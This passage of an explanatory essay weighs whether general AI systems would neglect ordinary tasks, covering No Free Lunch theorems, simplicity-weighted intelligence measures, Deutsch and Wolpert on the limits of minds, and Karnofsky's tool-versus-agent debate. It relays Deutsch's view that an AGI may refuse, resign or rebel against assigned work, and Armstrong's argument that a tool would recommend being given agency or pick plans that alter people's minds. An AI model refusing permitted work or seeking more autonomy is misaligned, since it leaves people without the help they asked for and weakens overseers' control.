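Some learners do not need the rule. Schmidhuber notes that in traditional unsupervised learning, where a program looks for regularities in data without being told the right answers, someone else chooses the data. Similarly, developers choose the text used to pre-train language models. Reinforcement learning does require exploration, since a model has to try different outputs to discover which ones earn a reward. But when the task is an expense sheet, the useful exploration is among ways of doing the expense sheet, because a model that learned to abandon it and prove theorems would lose the reward.

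Yudkowsky's machine settles into repetition because it has nearly exhausted the possible improvements. A mind with capable rivals in a changing world may always have more to learn, and so would keep trying new things. But what it explored would still depend on what it was competing for. An accounting system competing with other accounting systems would keep up with new tax rules and new kinds of fraud, and it would lose customers if it stopped doing the accounts.

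Once training is over, the formula gives even less support to the idea of a bored machine. If developers freeze a model's weights before release, and those weights are its compressor, then the old and new compressors are identical. The reward for compression progress is therefore zero on every task, whether the model is reading a deep theorem or a taxi receipt. This argument is not conclusive, because a frozen model can still pick up patterns within a single conversation. Training might also leave a model with a taste for novelty that outlasts its usefulness, as Yudkowsky thinks evolution did in people. Whether it has done so in current models is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure what those models choose.

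Whether a mind finds something dull, then, depends on what it wants as well as what it knows. An expense sheet is worthless to an agent that seeks only compression progress and already knows how to add. To a machine whose only goal is balanced books, the same sheet matters more than anything else, and to a paperclip maximiser it matters if it helps to pay for wire. All three could be equally intelligent and have the same range. Anyone who asserts step 2 therefore has to say which kind of mind they mean and give evidence about its goals, because calling a mind "general" does not specify its goals.

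## 1997–2025: How small a share of all possible questions do people ask?

Counting questions supports step 1 of the argument, that people want answers to only a tiny share of possible questions. But the same count applies to every mind, including general ones, so it gives no reason to prefer narrow systems. The size of the share also depends on how the questions are weighted, and there is no agreed way to do that.

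### Counting the questions

An expense form with 20 yes-or-no boxes, such as whether there is a receipt and whether a manager has signed, can be filled in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. A rule for paying expenses gives a yes or a no for each of them, so there are 2^(2^20), or about 10^315,653, possible rules. Mathematicians call such a rule a Boolean function. Anyone who asks which forms the company should pay is asking for one of these functions.

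The company's actual rule is probably short, for example "pay if there is a receipt and a signature". There are two descriptions of one bit, four of two bits, and so on, so any given language has fewer than 2^1001 descriptions of 1,000 bits or less. This means that fewer than one rule in 10^315,351 has a description that short. Nearly all the others are arbitrary lists of a million answers, under which the company would pay one form and reject an almost identical one for no reason.

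A cheap phone could still store any one of these rules as a table of 1,048,576 bits. But a table for more than 260 yes-or-no inputs would need more bits than there are atoms in the universe, as Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) point out in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* A machine with *B* bits of memory, counting whatever a user tells it, can compute at most 2^*B* different functions. With 10^18 bits, it can compute fewer than one in 2^(10^30) of the possible rules for a form with 100 boxes.

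Every finite mind, whether a chess program, a person or Claude, can therefore answer only a tiny share of all possible questions. Suppose a narrow system can compute 2^500 functions and a general one 2^1000. Both are practically zero as a share of the total, but the general system can compute 2^500 times as many functions. An office worker can't tell from either number whether a system can handle a particular form.

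The count also doesn't show that a general mind has anything better to think about than expenses. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard bound. If a string of *n* bits is chosen at random, with all strings equally likely, the chance that a program at least *k* bits shorter can produce it is at most 2^(1−*k*). Fewer than one in 10^29 of the rules for the 20-box form can therefore be compressed by even 100 of their million bits. The rest are like the white noise that Schmidhuber's curious agents abandon, so by his theory nearly all the questions people never ask are duller than the ones they do. Step 2 might still be true, because there are enough exceptions to occupy a mind forever, but the size of the question space is not evidence for it.

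### The No Free Lunch theorem

People often cite a theorem from 1997 as a mathematical case for specialised systems. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied programs that look for a good solution by trying one candidate after another. There are finitely many candidates and possible scores, the program never tries the same candidate twice, and it learns nothing about the problem except the scores of the candidates it has tried. For any two such search methods *a*₁ and *a*₂,

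Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

Here *f* is a problem, which assigns a score to each candidate, and each sum runs over all possible problems. P is the probability that a method that tries *m* candidates gets the sequence of scores *d*. Because the two sides are equal for every sequence, any measure of performance based on the scores has the same average for both methods.

Suppose there are three drawers, each of which may hold a receipt, and a searcher can open two. Under the fixed method, the searcher opens the left drawer and then the middle one. Under the adaptive method, the searcher opens the right drawer first, then the middle one if the right drawer held a receipt and the left one if it didn't. In the table, 1 means a drawer holds a receipt.

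| Left, middle, right | Receipts found by the fixed method | Receipts found by the adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

The adaptive method gains nothing from reacting to what it finds, because across the eight arrangements, a receipt in the right drawer doesn't make one in the middle drawer more likely.

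This result requires every arrangement to count equally. If a clerk always fills the drawers from the right, only 000, 001, 011 and 111 ever occur, and the adaptive method finds five receipts while the fixed method finds three. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, explains a later refinement, which is that all methods have the same average on a set of problems if, and only if, the set includes every rearrangement of the scores in each of its problems. The three arrangements with a single receipt form such a set, and both methods find two receipts across them. The clerk's four arrangements don't, because they include 001 but not 100. Researchers have shown that some common kinds of problem, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, also don't meet this condition.

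Under the theorem, neither narrow nor general systems beat blind search on average over all possible problems, so narrow systems have no overall advantage. A method can beat blind search only on problems that suit it, and Wolpert and Macready call such a method "aligned" with those problems. McDermott rejects the common paraphrase that an algorithm must be specialised to a domain to do well, and argues that existing general-purpose algorithms may already be specialised to the problems people care about. In this sense, one "specialised" system could handle accounting, chemistry and wedding planning.

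Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that he meant the equal weighting only as a tool for proofs, not as a description of the world. He also warns that unequal weights do not by themselves justify any particular method. For example, if the clerk filled the drawers from the left, the fixed method would win five to four, so a searcher needs to know how the clerk fills them.

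In his most surprising example, two scientists compare the same learning programs on data they have held back. One picks the program that did best and the other picks the one that did worst, yet averaged over all possible problems, their choices perform equally well on new cases. Wolpert notes that nobody disputes the practice of testing on held-back data, although nobody has formalised the assumption behind it. The example also shows why an AI with many algorithms to choose from would not escape the theorem, contrary to a suggestion by Yampolskiy (2021) in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*. A procedure for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too.

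### What real problems have in common

Lin and colleagues use physics to explain why neural networks work in practice. There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale pictures with a million pixels and 256 possible values per pixel. If the probability that a picture shows a cat followed no pattern, a cat detector would need a separate probability for every picture. Yet networks with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers recognise cats quite well. Lin and colleagues argue that this is possible because the data people care about mostly come from simple processes. The formulas for these processes tend to combine only a few variables at a time, nearby things affect each other most, and the same law often holds everywhere.

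An arbitrary rule for scoring the expense form's 20 boxes requires 1,048,576 numbers. If the score depends only on single boxes and pairs of boxes, 211 numbers are enough (one constant, 20 for the boxes and 190 for the pairs). If the only pairs that matter are neighbours, 40 are enough. Lin and colleagues also prove that four artificial neurons can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy, so a small network can compute formulas of this kind. Their argument explains why a small network can represent a useful function, but not why training finds it.

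Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, give a more specific account for pictures. Brightness usually changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge. In the 1990s, Ruderman and Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park and found that this pattern looks statistically the same at different scales. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks generalise to new pictures because they are well tuned to such features, and add that learning can fail on data that lack these features.

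That explanation would fit a world of narrow systems just as well, with one system learning the regularities of pictures and another those of bookkeeping. Goldblum and colleagues therefore asked whether different domains share any structure. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, arranged each row as an image, and trained image-recognition networks on the results. The networks predicted well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated, and the researchers attribute almost all of this success to the networks' bias towards simple solutions.

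Another experiment measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to various number sequences. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence grew longer. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15, for instance, has a short formula, *i* × (*i* + 2). Larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly, and even untrained networks with random weights were biased towards them. A single learner with this bias can do well in many domains if simple patterns are common in all of them.

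Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the No Free Lunch theorems should not be used to argue for specialised learners. Wolpert has objected that earlier attempts to refute the theorems with the mathematics of program length simply assumed that some problems are more likely than others. He is right about the logic, but the builders of a narrow weather model also make an assumption, that tomorrow's weather will follow past patterns. A general learner needs the further assumption that domains have some patterns in common, and the experiments support it for the datasets they covered. They don't show that a general learner would beat a well-made specialist at the specialist's own task.

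Goldblum and colleagues also calculate how many test examples a program would need to choose specialist models automatically. With 20,000, it could pick the best of 100 million candidates, with a better than 99 per cent chance that the chosen model's true error was within 3.4 per cent of its measured error. A system that did this for every new task would itself be general, even if each model it picked was narrow.

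### Weighting questions by simplicity

Equal weights are impossible once the set of questions is infinite, because no positive number can be added up infinitely often to make a total of 1. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who later worked at Google DeepMind, faced this problem when they wanted a single score for how well an agent does across all environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the score as

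Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every μ in *E*

- π is the agent, meaning anything that chooses actions in the light of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards. A chess game that pays 1 for a win is an example.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
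- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, for programs that run on a chosen "reference machine".
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with a complexity of 10 bits and a complicated one with 30. A generalist that earns 0.5 in each environment would score over 500,000 times as high as a specialist that earns 1 in the complicated environment and 0 in the simple one. For this reason, Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score, below that of a crude learner that just keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

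Someone who needs an AI system for only one job may not need a general one. Somebody who wanted to win at chess should still pick Deep Blue. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the same point about AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score for generality. You would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system would drive better because it starts out knowing a good deal about our particular environment, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

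Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the definition is hard to turn into a practical test because no program can calculate *K* exactly. Others reject the weights. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does not accept that justification.

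A more basic difficulty is that the weights depend on the choice of reference machine, an idealised computer with its own programming language. A program that is short in one language may be long in another. Switching machines changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 30 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a billion.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct weights that heavily favour an environment in which any departure from a chosen behaviour brings zero reward forever. If the chosen behaviour is "do nothing", an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. AIXI can also score close to the minimum if it is built with one machine's weights and tested with another's. Leike and Hutter call the machines behind such results unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory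 definition of a natural one. They describe a 2010 attempt to find a stable set of probabilities by having machines simulate one another, which failed because no such set exists.

The same construction applies to the share of questions that people want answered. By a lemma in the paper, one can give 99.9 per cent of the weight to any single computable environment, shrink the other weights to fit the remaining 0.1 per cent, and still have a legitimate universal weighting. Wanted questions then make up at least 99.9 per cent of the question space if the favoured environment is a bookkeeping job, and at most 0.1 per cent if it is one that nobody cares about. Step 1 is therefore true when all the rules for a form of fixed size are counted equally, but over all computable questions it is neither true nor false until someone chooses the weights. A defender of the argument can still use the equal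 count, but most of the rules it includes are noise.

### Wolfram's islands

In *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram (2023) uses an image generator, a model that turns descriptions into pictures, to imagine how an alien mind might see the world. The model converts each description into a list of numbers, which represents a point in a space with many dimensions. In a passage quoted by a project on Wolfram Cloud, he compares concepts to islands in this space, separated by "huge expanses" of what he calls inter-concept space. According to Audible's *Stephen Wolfram on AI, human-like minds & formal knowledge*, he estimates that people have named about 50,000 concepts, such as "cat" and "dog", and contrasts these with the infinite variety that an AI can generate within and between them.

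How much of the space the islands cover depends on their number, their size and the number of dimensions. Suppose each island is half as wide as the whole space in every direction. In 100 dimensions, 50,000 such islands would fill at most about 4 parts in 10^26 of the space. In 10 dimensions, they would have more than enough volume to fill it. A model's designers choose the number of dimensions for engineering reasons, so a tiny share may reflect that choice more than any limit on human thought.

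The comparison measures how well single words cover the pictures a model can make, not how many questions people ask or could ask. People also combine words, and 50,000 words yield about 3 × 10^23 five-word sequences, including descriptions of a cat with a spaniel's ears. A point between two islands may correspond to a picture nobody has a name for, but it isn't necessarily a problem worth solving for a person or a machine.

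### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers publicly disagreed about whether even people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and argued that brains are extremely general because they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

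Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment that LeCun had used to make his case in 2019. The optic nerve carries signals from the eye to the brain along roughly a million fibres. Suppose a surgeon cut the nerve and inserted a device that scrambled the fibres in a fixed way. All the information would still arrive, but neighbouring fibres would no longer carry neighbouring parts of the scene, as the brain is wired to receive them. LeCun is certain that the patient would never learn to see as well as other people, even if the surgery were done in infancy. There are about 10^5,565,709 ways to arrange a million fibres, so on his view human vision is adapted to a tiny fraction of them. Image networks learned from tables of airline delays, which suggests that such a mismatch needn't prevent learning altogether, but LeCun claims only that the patient would see less well.

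François Chollet, another AI researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, gives an example backed by experiments. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of cities. But when experimenters asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest possible rules, always going to the farthest unvisited city.

The count of possible rules shows that LeCun is right about range, and Hassabis's phrase "given enough time" leaves out how much time that might be. A learner that had to see every way of filling in a form with 100 checkboxes, at a billion forms a second, would need about 40 trillion years. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, replies to Hassabis that finite brains can handle only "a tiny sliver" of possible problems.

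Hassabis is right that "general" need not mean "universal", and *Response to Blake Richards* also makes this point. Chollet uses "generality" for the range of tasks within human experience and "universality" for any task that could practically arise in our universe. Even universality in this sense leaves out most of the problems in the No Free Lunch theorem.

Their disagreement has little bearing on whether people should use general or narrow systems. By LeCun's standard, a system that could do everything people do would still be specialised, but an office worker who could use it for her spreadsheets, her contracts and her wedding seating plan would have no reason to call it narrow.

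## 2011–2023: Can anyone know what a general mind could think about?

Counting functions shows that every mind's range is limited, but not which questions fall within that range. Philosophers were asking which questions a mind might miss well before anyone applied the problem to general AI. In 1984 the British philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed studying the space of possible minds. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) describes this space as including animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. According to *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014), Sloman thought the space had many discontinuities rather than a single line between things with minds and things without. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory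 if its ways of forming concepts can never allow it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the idea of an electron, and McGinn argued that humans are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness.

A mind can recognise a problem even if it can't understand the answer. McGinn imagines a mind whose every idea must copy something it has perceived. It couldn't form the idea of an atom, so it could never explain why ice melts, but it might notice that melting needs explaining. If humans are in this position, they would want help from a mind that can form a wider range of ideas. Critics doubt that McGinn showed humans are in this position with consciousness. Demircioğlu, in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, argues that McGinn's reasons for thinking people cannot find the explanation conflict with his belief that a natural one exists. *Psychological Closure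 Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) distinguishes between finding an answer intuitive and being able to represent it. Mathematicians, for example, prove theorems about four-dimensional space even though nobody can picture it.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, argues that people can explain anything that can be explained. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* examines the main passage, in which he responds to the suggestion that parts of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. He says people can use computers to make up for a lack of speed or memory, as they have long used pencil and paper. If no amount of either would help, he argues, part of the world would be inexplicable, and he considers that idea no better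 than an appeal to the supernatural.

Deutsch also relies on the principle that a general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can, because it can chain its small set of simple operations in any order. A pocket calculator, by contrast, can do only the operations its makers built in. In his essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he says that a general-purpose computer could imitate any physical process in as much detail as anyone liked, given enough time and memory. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, subject only to differences in speed and memory that technology can remove.

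The charge of supernaturalism does not apply to McGinn, who points out that electrons are natural even though monkeys can't conceive of them. Deutsch must therefore also claim that people have crossed a threshold that monkeys haven't, and that minds past it do not differ in kind. The success of science is some evidence for this, but a species with blind spots would have a similar record, because that record would include only things it was able to explain.

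### A person who can refuse

Deutsch thinks an AGI would be a person. In "Creative Blocks" he says that people are distinctive because they create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that an AGI would have to do the same. It could also criticise its own objectives, which he regards as ideas like any others. His 2019 essay uses chess as an example. An AGI could learn to win, but it could also choose to lose, abandon a winning line for a more interesting one, or invent a new game. A chess engine can't make those choices, because its designers made it strong by confining its search to moves likely to lead to a win.

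This view doesn't support step 2. If an AGI and a human can think about the same things, people's questions make up the same share of what each can think about, and many humans work as accountants. But the view does make the refusals in step 3 a real possibility, and Deutsch would object to training them away. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises a talk in which Deutsch called it slavery to shackle an AGI's thinking. He expects some enslaved AGIs to rebel, as human slaves did.

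Deutsch's position therefore gives people who only want their expenses done a reason to prefer narrow systems. He calls building a chess-playing AI "a wonderful thing", but thinks building an AGI that couldn't help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child who could not choose a path in life. An employer could offer an AGI a job, but would have to accept that it might resign. That need not happen often, since human accountants are also free to resign and most stay in their jobs. Deutsch sees no reason why AGIs brought up in a decent society should generally become its enemies.

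Whether this applies to current general systems depends on what "general" means. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". By that standard, a system could answer questions in every domain and still not be an AGI. He also wrote in 2019 that every gain in AI capability had come from narrowing a program's range of potential thoughts, and that building an AGI would require no longer training programs to meet testable objectives. But Anthropic used such objectives to train Claude, the general system that found the Riemann proof. Deutsch could reply that finding a proof isn't thinking in his sense. If so, a system that isn't a person can do both mathematics and bookkeeping for people, and his warning about refusal doesn't apply to it.

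### Limited memory and time

Deutsch's case depends heavily on the condition "given enough time and memory". One commenter in the forum discussion objects that a truly universal machine needs infinite memory, which neither humans nor AIs have. On this view, a large enough difference in quantity amounts to a difference in kind.

Somebody who read one line of the 17-million-line Riemann proof every five seconds, for eight hours a day, would finish in about eight years. A proof a hundred times as long would take eight centuries. Yampolskiy suggests a similar test for tasks that no human can learn, which is to estimate how fast a person learns and check whether 120 years would be enough.

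A better explanation might be shorter. Most people can't multiply 317 by 913 in their heads, but a child with a pencil and ordinary numerals can do it in a few lines. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) traces historical cases in which mathematicians overcame the limits of their minds by inventing a new formalism, and treats those limits as a force that has shaped mathematics. *The nature of properly human mathematics* (2022) looks for the point where new formalisms stop helping, by comparing human abilities with the complexity of what mathematicians study.

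Some provable statements have no short proof. As statements get longer, the proofs that some of them need outgrow any formula a computer could evaluate. If a program could calculate a limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof from the length of the statement, it could search every text up to that limit and find out whether the statement was provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can find this out for every statement in standard logic. This limits AIs as well as people, although a faster machine with more memory will get further.

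Following the steps of a computation is also different from understanding it. A commenter in the same discussion says that with an endless notebook and endless time he could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, which soon produces numbers far too large to write down, without understanding what the answer meant. Another says that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing why. He accepts that gradual additions to his brain might let his future self understand anything, but says his present self still couldn't follow an explanation that required them. Under Deutsch's remedy, today's office worker therefore couldn't follow such an explanation until she had the extra hardware.

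The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast raised a related difficulty by asking Deutsch whether the least literate Americans could have invented the theory of quantum computing. By the host's figures, between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans in a literacy survey had the lowest level of skill, at which people can't total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch's account of prehistory suggests that failing to do something doesn't prove a person is incapable of it. He thinks that early humans had adequate brains but made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures suppressed new ideas. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can attribute any human failure to upbringing, lack of interest or lack of time.

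### Wolpert's questions

David Wolpert, who co-wrote the No Free Lunch theorem, suspects that human minds are much more limited than Deutsch believes. Wolpert (2022), in the essay *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, builds his case around twelve questions. They include the following:

- Are people clever or stupid by any standard except their own?
- Why are modern scientists able to do so much that their distant ancestors never needed to do?
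- Do people write mathematics as finite strings of symbols because reality has that form, or because their minds do?
- Is it luck that human mathematics fits the physical world, or do people notice only the parts that it fits?
- Could anyone test whether human science and mathematics can capture all of reality?

Wolpert compares people to a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature that can't answer a question or even conceive of what a question is. He asks whether people lack some equally basic notion. This would be worse than the closure McGinn described, because nobody would notice a problem that needed solving. An excerpt from the popular version of the essay, published by the Santa Fe Institute, uses the example of his dog, which can fetch a ball but presumably can't imagine that people made its food can out of rocks.

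Wolpert's doubts about mathematics start from language. He calls language a cognitive prosthesis, meaning an aid that extends what a brain can do, and describes it as "horribly limited". A written proof is a finite series of finite strings, built from a fixed stock of symbols. Georg Cantor found in the nineteenth century that such strings can't describe everything mathematicians talk about. All finite texts can go in one list, with the shortest first and texts of equal length in alphabetical order. Endless sequences of 0s and 1s can't. Suppose someone offers a complete list that begins like this:

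| | First digit | Second digit | Third digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sequence 1** | **0** | 1 | 0 |
| **Sequence 2** | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| **Sequence 3** | 0 | 0 | **1** |

The digits on the diagonal are 0, 1, 1. Swapping each digit gives 1, 0, 0, and continuing this way produces a sequence that differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place. The list is therefore incomplete, as any such list would be. There are more endless sequences than finite texts, so most of the sequences have no description in any given language.

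This limit is real, but people discovered it and can prove it in a paragraph, so they can know something about a collection even when they can't describe most of its members. The limit also gives a general AI system no advantage over people, because a digital computer works with finite strings too, and developers train language models largely on strings that humans wrote.

Better evidence of a gap between minds would be a task that machines can do and people can't. Yampolskiy lists several, including telling from a picture of someone's retina whether they smoke and recovering a password from the sound of typing. Narrow systems did all of them, which shows that exceeding human ability doesn't require a general mind. Anyone can also understand these tasks from a one-line description, so they aren't examples of something people can't imagine. Nobody could give such an example, so Wolpert's suspicion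 is as hard to test as Deutsch's confidence.

Wolpert suggests that people might learn more from alien intelligences or from a machine built to investigate what its makers can't comprehend. They might not understand the answers. Even so, someone blind from birth can establish that other people see colours by handing them secretly marked socks and checking that they sort the socks correctly every time. A machine willing to be tested, unlike Lem's Honest Annie, could similarly demonstrate an ability it couldn't explain.

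### What follows from not knowing

Deutsch and Wolpert disagree about what is unknown. If Deutsch is right, we already know the range of thoughts an AGI could have, because it is the same as ours, but nobody can know in advance which thoughts it will choose. He says that there is no way to prove what it will never think, short of running it. A standard argument in computer science supports a version of this claim. Suppose a program could read the code of any mind and correctly predict whether that mind would ever think about prime numbers. Somebody could put a copy of the program inside a mind and instruct the mind to do the opposite of whatever the copy predicted. The prediction would then be wrong, so no program can do this for every mind. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved related limits on all physical devices that make predictions, whatever the laws of physics.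 These results rule out a method that works for every system, but we can still prove what some particular systems will never do. For example, it is easy to show that a chess engine which can output only legal moves will never produce anything else, such as a tax return.

If Wolpert is right about people, some other mind might be able to think about far more than they can, and human questions would be a small part of its range. That would support step 2.

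Some invented numbers show how much the uncertainty between these two views matters for step 2. Suppose a mind with a vast range would have a 60 per cent chance of finding people's questions dull, and a mind with a range like ours a 20 per cent chance. Someone sure that the range was vast would put the probability of step 2 at 60 per cent. Someone who thought the two ranges equally likely would put it at 40 per cent, a third lower. Both starting percentages would depend on the mind's goals, which its range doesn't determine.

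A cautious reader may still prefer a system whose range is known. A payroll program that can output only amounts of money cannot, by design, produce answers to unrelated problems, and its owner can know this without understanding minds in general. The owner still has to test the amounts, because they might be wrong.

The owner of a general system has to rely on testing to check for that failure too. If the system completes 300 payrolls without abandoning any, the owner can be about 95 per cent confident that it abandons fewer than one in 100, since a system that abandoned one in 100 would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing all 300. Reaching the same confidence about one in a million would take roughly three million payrolls with none abandoned. Both figures assume that later jobs resemble the test jobs and that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

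This is probably good enough for a payroll, since somebody can notice a missed run and do it again. It isn't good enough for a computer in charge of nuclear weapons, where it would be sensible to give up a good deal of ability for a known range. But a known range has drawbacks even in the payroll office. If the company buys a firm abroad and has to pay forty people under another country's tax law, a program that handles only domestic wages can't help.

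## 2011–2019: Tools and separate services in place of one general agent

A company that has to pay forty people under foreign tax law needs a system that can learn that law, but it may not want the system to move money unsupervised. In the 2010s, two people proposed ways to provide wide-ranging help without a single general agent. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a general system that reports its conclusions and leaves people to act on them. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested a large collection of limited services, including some that would build new services when people wanted them.

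### A general system modelled on Google Maps

In 2011 Karnofsky was assessing the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked. Its staff expected a powerful AI to pursue its own goals, and wanted to find out how to make those goals friendly before anyone built one. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, shared the institute's fears. By phone and email, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) debated whether a powerful AI would have to act at all. Karnofsky pictured a general system that works like Google Maps, where the user names a destination, gets a route, asks for another if they need to avoid a road, and then does the driving.

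Karnofsky sketched a program that would work out from the user's request how to score outcomes, predict the outcome of each possible action, and report the action with the highest score. He thought only the prediction step would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

Karnofsky published the idea in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part, which describes tools and agents as two procedures with the same first step.

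| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Step 1** | Calculate which action would maximise a chosen quantity, given the existing data | Calculate which action would maximise a chosen quantity, given the existing data |
| **Step 2** | Explain the result to the user, including the action, its likely effects and the alternatives | Carry out the action |

If someone asked for the cheapest way to get thirty people to a conference, a tool would list trains and flights with their prices, while an agent would buy the tickets.

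Karnofsky argued that neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so it has no wants and no reason to deceive its user. If he was right, a general system built as such a tool could do people's errands without pursuing other goals. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument for narrow systems would then not apply to it, however wide its range.

He also answered three objections. The first was that a self-improving AI would become an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and stop, leaving a better tool. The second was that collecting data is itself an action. He replied that a tool can take its data as given and recommend that people collect more. The third was that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power. He thought anyone that reckless would ignore safety research too, so the remedy was security against such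 people.

Tallinn had raised a simpler objection, that a programmer could add a "main loop" that queries the tool for the best next action, carries it out and repeats. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably turn the tool into an agent, but he didn't expect many people to want one. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect the two, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Connecting them was difficult, but Waymo's self-driving cars now plan a route and drive it.

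### Plans that nobody can check

Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that showing someone a plan is much easier to describe in English than to program. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool reports that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could tell the tool to favour plans that people understand and predictions that come true, but some predictions could come true because people believe them, as when a patient wrongly told that his illness is hopeless gives up treatment.

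Yudkowsky also doubted that most software only makes suggestions, as Google Maps does. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell shares far too quickly for anyone to approve each order. People notice the programs that make suggestions because they interact with those programs directly.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, thought nearly the whole problem lay in getting the tool to explain its plan. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, points out that a powerful tool's best plan for ending human suffering would be a list of emails to send, laboratories to fund and commands to type. The user would depend on the tool's summary to know whether the list amounted to "cure all diseases" or "kill all humans". If the tool scored summaries by whether people would later approve of them, a plan that altered people's minds could score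 highest. He concluded that a tool was slightly safer than an agent.

Two years later, Armstrong made a shorter argument in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). He starts from the fact that a good plan uses the best resources available to the user, which include the tool itself. Suppose an office would gain £3,000 by clearing its backlog of expense claims by Friday, and asks a tool how to do it.

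- Hiring temporary staff costs £800 and has a 90 per cent chance of success, so it is worth £1,900 on average.
- Giving the tool access to the accounts and letting it process the claims costs £20 and has a 99 per cent chance, so it is worth £2,950.

The tool recommends making itself an agent because of the prices and the probabilities, and it needs no desire for freedom to do so. A commenter objected that a system told to do one finite thing and stop would not acquire lasting goals, just as Google Maps doesn't direct you to Timbuktu when you ask for Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that the instruction to suggest a plan and stop does not restrict what the plan contains. He acknowledged that his argument was certain only in a toy setting, and that it would take much longer to establish how far it applied to real systems.

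Armstrong's argument is a good reason to expect tools to recommend agents, but the office can still reject the recommendation. The argument doesn't show that a tool would deceive anyone to become an agent, which would require a further assumption about how its developers had set its preferences. The danger from unreadable plans also depends on the question. Nobody can try out a plan for ending human suffering, but an office worker can test a new spreadsheet formula on a column whose total she already knows.

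### Why Branwen expected agents to win

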